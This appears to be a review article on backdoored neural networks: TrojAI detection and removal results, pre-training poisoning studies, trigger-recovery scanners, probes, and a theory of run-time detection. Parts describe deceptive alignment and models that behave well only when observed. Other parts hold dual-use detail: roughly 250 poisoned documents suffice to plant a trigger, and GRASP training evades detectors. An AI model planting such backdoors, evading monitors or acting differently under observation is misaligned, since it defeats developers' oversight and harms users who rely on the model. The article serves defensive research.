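For the February 2021 round, the evaluators trained a method to combine the best submission from each team. The combination had a cross-entropy of 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the best single detector, but the improvement was less consistent on holdout models.

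### False alarms and natural trojans

Some of the false alarms may have come from natural trojans, which are weaknesses that act like backdoors but arise in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their football pitches. An army might then get the model to label its base a school by building a pitch there, which would work much like a trigger.

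The evaluators looked for such cases by picking out clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In the March 2021 text round, they made up 36 of the 252 clean models, and half of the 36 had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. In several rounds, the misjudged models had gone through stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool.

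This shows that some clean models are hard to classify, but not that they contain natural trojans. The evaluators tested for natural trojans more directly by searching clean and trojaned image models from September 2022 for patches that would cause consistent errors. They found some in both, with similar success rates once they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger. Among the remaining patches, those similar to the planted triggers in size and position never worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the program's scores. The final report's summary nevertheless says that such weaknesses often caused false alarms, a stronger claim than these experiments support.

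False alarms would matter more outside the program, where trojaned models are presumably much rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI test set, where half the models are trojaned, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If only one in 1,000 downloaded models were trojaned, the detector would flag about 100 clean models for every trojaned one.

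### Attempts at removal

Discarding every suspicious model is expensive, and Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a user might be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. TrojAI held two rounds on removal in 2024. The evaluators measured success by

fidelity = (S_before − S_after)/S_before × A_after/A_before,

where S is the attack success rate and A is clean accuracy. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on the accuracy that remains.

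In the image round, a method from the research institute SRI reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, and triggers still worked about 7% of the time. The method compares a model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects that activity before the model produces its output. The backdoor stays in the weights. SRI had also trained the method on 288 models from an earlier traffic sign round, half of them trojaned, which is more than most users would have. Removing selected weights had a fidelity of only 0.52 and reduced accuracy on clean models to 51%.

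Results for language models were much worse. The evaluators replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. By late December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Clean models raise the fidelity score because they earn full marks for having no backdoor. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to about 41%, but its MMLU score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.

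Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal of a backdoor. Even a low attack success rate after repair is measured only on triggers that evaluators know about and test.

### Harder attacks and larger models

Most TrojAI rounds used fairly simple attacks, and the evaluators generally selected models whose triggers worked reliably. An attacker who knows how detectors work can do more to evade them. Researchers in the program showed this with GRASP, a training method that makes a model's response change less abruptly around its trigger. GRASP evaded detectors that find triggers by following such changes.

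In TrojAI, the evaluators planted the backdoors and the teams looked for them. The Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022, also let competitors act as attackers. In one track, competitors had to tell clean networks from trojaned ones, and in another they had to identify the target label and the trigger. In the evasive trojans track, they built backdoored networks that had to meet a set specification and be as hard as possible for the organisers' detectors to recognise. This track is a better test than TrojAI of how well a detector works against an opponent who adapts.

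TrojAI models had up to 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list models above about 7 billion parameters, speech models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need work. The program's tests cannot show how well its detectors would work on any of these.

The evaluators also briefly tested whether a model could develop a hidden behaviour without an attacker. They trained simple agents in settings that rewarded good behaviour under observation and different behaviour otherwise. No agent learned to switch between the two through ordinary training, but the evaluators could easily plant the same behaviour by poisoning the training.

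## Planted hidden behaviours in alignment research

Like the TrojAI evaluators, researchers in AI alignment ask whether a model could develop a hidden behaviour without an attacker. The field tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. One worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops when they are missing. Ordinary tests would miss this for the same reason they miss a backdoor. An attacker could plant such a behaviour, but ordinary training might also produce it.

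To study hidden behaviours, alignment researchers borrowed a procedure from backdoor research. They train a model to behave differently when a chosen signal appears, train it further, and then check whether the behaviour has survived and whether a detector can find it. Gu and colleagues ran an early version of this test when they retrained their backdoored traffic sign network on Swedish signs. Alignment researchers call models built for such tests "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the main reason for using them, which is that researchers know what behaviour was planted. When misbehaviour arises naturally, they often do not know the right answer and cannot easily control for other influences.

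Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) that behaviours they had planted in language models survived the standard safety training they tried. Reese and colleagues recount this result, as do Li and Fung in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

### Survival through later training

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of conversations and human preferences to teach it to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. An outsider can influence the pre-training data more easily, since anyone can publish a web page.

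In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents inserted at random positions. These documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers then post-trained the models in both common ways, on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones.

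They tried to plant four effects, each in separate models:

- **Gibberish.** A trigger makes the model produce meaningless text. After post-training, it still did so on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.
- **Leaking the prompt.** A trigger makes the model repeat the text it has received, which may include private instructions. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
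- **False or biased beliefs.** The model favours one product over another, or gets a fact wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California. This effect also lasted. It needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor.
- **Unsafe answers.** A trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the researchers found no consistent increase in unsafe answers.

The last result contrasts with Anthropic's, but it is weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors, because the trigger still changed the models' output drastically, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent unsafe answer because they were trained on only about 5% of the full dataset.

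Unlike general post-training, the method tested in *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) is designed to remove backdoors. The defender plants additional backdoors with known triggers, which draws the model's internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors together, and then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers again. This cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept accuracy within 0.5% of the original model's. That success rate is far lower than the rate after the best entry's repair in TrojAI's blind test on language models, but the figure comes from the method's developers, who also chose the attacks.

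### The number of poisoned documents

A 0.1% share of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens. If attackers needed to control a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They also varied the amount of clean text in some set-ups and repeated each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was a switch to gibberish after a trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure before post-training.

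Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

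Zhang and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. They also tested smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish attack, which clearly worked when at least 0.001% of their dataset, or 1 million tokens, was poisoned. The next smaller amount they tried was 100,000 tokens. The threshold in both studies therefore seems to be somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens, although Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured it before.

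Souly and colleagues also resumed the pre-training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

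Further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The speed depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the training data, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive safety training. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence about what it takes to plant a simple behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour would remain in a finished chatbot. More complex behaviours may also need more data.

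### Probes for a known trigger

If a planted behaviour survives, a monitor might still detect it in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Reese and colleagues describe a test of linear probes on 40 language models that the evaluators had trained for the April 2024 TrojAI round, including some they did not use in the round.

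For each trojan, the evaluators collected the activations at the last token of many prompts. They averaged them separately for prompts on which the trojan was active (μ_T) and for all other prompts (μ_C). The score for a new prompt with activations h is

score = h · (μ_T − μ_C),

which is higher when h lies further in the direction of the triggered prompts. A probe might simply learn to recognise the last word of the trigger, so the evaluators repeated the test with that word at the end of the clean prompts. This made the probes useless at the model's input, where they could do no better than guess, but hardly affected the best results from later layers. Accuracy levelled off after about the fourth layer.

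The mean ROC-AUC, taking the best layer for each trojan, was 0.935. It depended heavily on where the evaluators had placed the attacker's response in the training examples. The mean was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The model's learning rate, the share of poisoned data and the length of the trigger mattered far less.

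These scores are somewhat inflated because the evaluators picked the best layer using the test data. More importantly, training each probe required examples containing the trigger, which a user who suspects an unknown backdoor does not have. A successful probe also does not reveal how to disable the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

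### Recovering an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried to find triggers without any such examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
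2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Place each candidate before a few simple questions. The scanner favours candidates that the model processes almost separately from the question, that make its output unusually predictable, and that make its normal answer unlikely.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

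The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including two built by others. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply, and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. The scanner often did not need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

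The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so small a sample, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the tool with a perfect score in the April 2024 TrojAI round. It detected about 77% of their backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 83% for their own scanner.

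The claim that the scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim holds only for its first three steps. The last step measured either how uniform the replies had become or how often the code had security flaws, and the researchers chose these measures to suit the behaviours they had planted. A different behaviour might need another measure, which the defender would have to think of.

The method also works mainly for triggers that are fixed strings. A model that behaves well only when tested would more likely respond to the meaning of its input, such as signs that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers, assuming that the defender already knows the bad behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour without the trigger, then interpreted those changes. This approach recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed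 in more realistic settings.

A detection method may help an investigator even if it does not find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that drops its safety training when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The paper's method produced prompts about playing an archaic character, which are close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor.

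### A theory of detection at run time

Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that some backdoors escape any efficient test of the model alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, which is to judge whether one particular input is a trigger. They chose the problem as an analogy for deceptive alignment, since a developer could likewise monitor each input while the model runs. Their definition takes the form of a game:

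1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal classifier f from some class F.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which pair it is.

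The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a classifier for every possible combination of labels. If VC(F) is 1,000, the defender can win reliably only when the backdoor changes far fewer than one in 1,000 inputs. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game because a classifier that makes such a narrow exception is unusual for its class. The defender can therefore learn new classifiers from small samples of the suspicious one's answers and let them vote on the input. Most of the samples will miss the exception, so the vote shows what a normal classifier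 would answer.

This general strategy is far too slow. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the exception.

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defence requires no learning and counts the questions on the path to each answer. In a tree with 1,000 possible end points, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance (1,000/2²⁰) of reaching one at least 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be that deep, so a long path is suspicious. They call such defences "mechanistic" because they examine how the model reaches its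 answer. They hope that a similar method could identify how a deceptive model detects that it is in training, but they have few examples so far.

### Planted behaviours as stand-ins

The main objection to this research is that an inserted behaviour may be easier or harder to detect and remove than one that arises in ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection to their own theory. They note that deceptive alignment has no counterpart to the theory's random trigger, because the behaviour would come from the model's architecture and training data. A defence that relies on learning a new classifier might then fail, since a similar learning process had produced the deception. They also note that a developer worried about deceptive alignment has access to the whole training process, an advantage that the defender in their game lacks.

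Experiments support the objection too. The TrojAI probes scored 0.998 or 0.865 depending on where the attacker's response appeared in the training examples, and nobody knows which case a natural behaviour would resemble. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a broader finding by Szablewski and colleagues (2026) that results about model organisms' internal workings depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. If the effect is unpredictable, researchers cannot simply correct for it. Reese and colleagues go further and claim that natural trojans in language models are generally harder to detect than injected ones, but their accompanying experiments examined only injected trojans and so do not test the claim.

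Other work suggests that planted behaviours and those learned incidentally may have more in common. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts, much like backdoored ones, but that learned to do so incidentally from their training data. It also cites evidence from Lasnier and colleagues (2026) that language-switching triggers rely largely on the same parts of the model that normally encode the output language. A planted behaviour can therefore build on abilities the model already has. Switching languages is an easy case, though, because the model could already use both languages.

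Defenders of planted test cases can reply that such cases still show whether a safeguard can fail. If safety training leaves a known behaviour in place, developers cannot assume that it removes every unknown one, even if the planted behaviour is unlike a natural one in other respects. Success on a planted behaviour is much weaker evidence that a safeguard will work on natural ones, since that success may depend on something peculiar to how researchers planted the behaviour.

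Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into large pre-training runs and check at the end which ones survive. Gaperon-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, already contains one from pre-training, which makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used this backdoor to test probes that identify which language a model is processing. After the trigger, the probes still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor checking those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.
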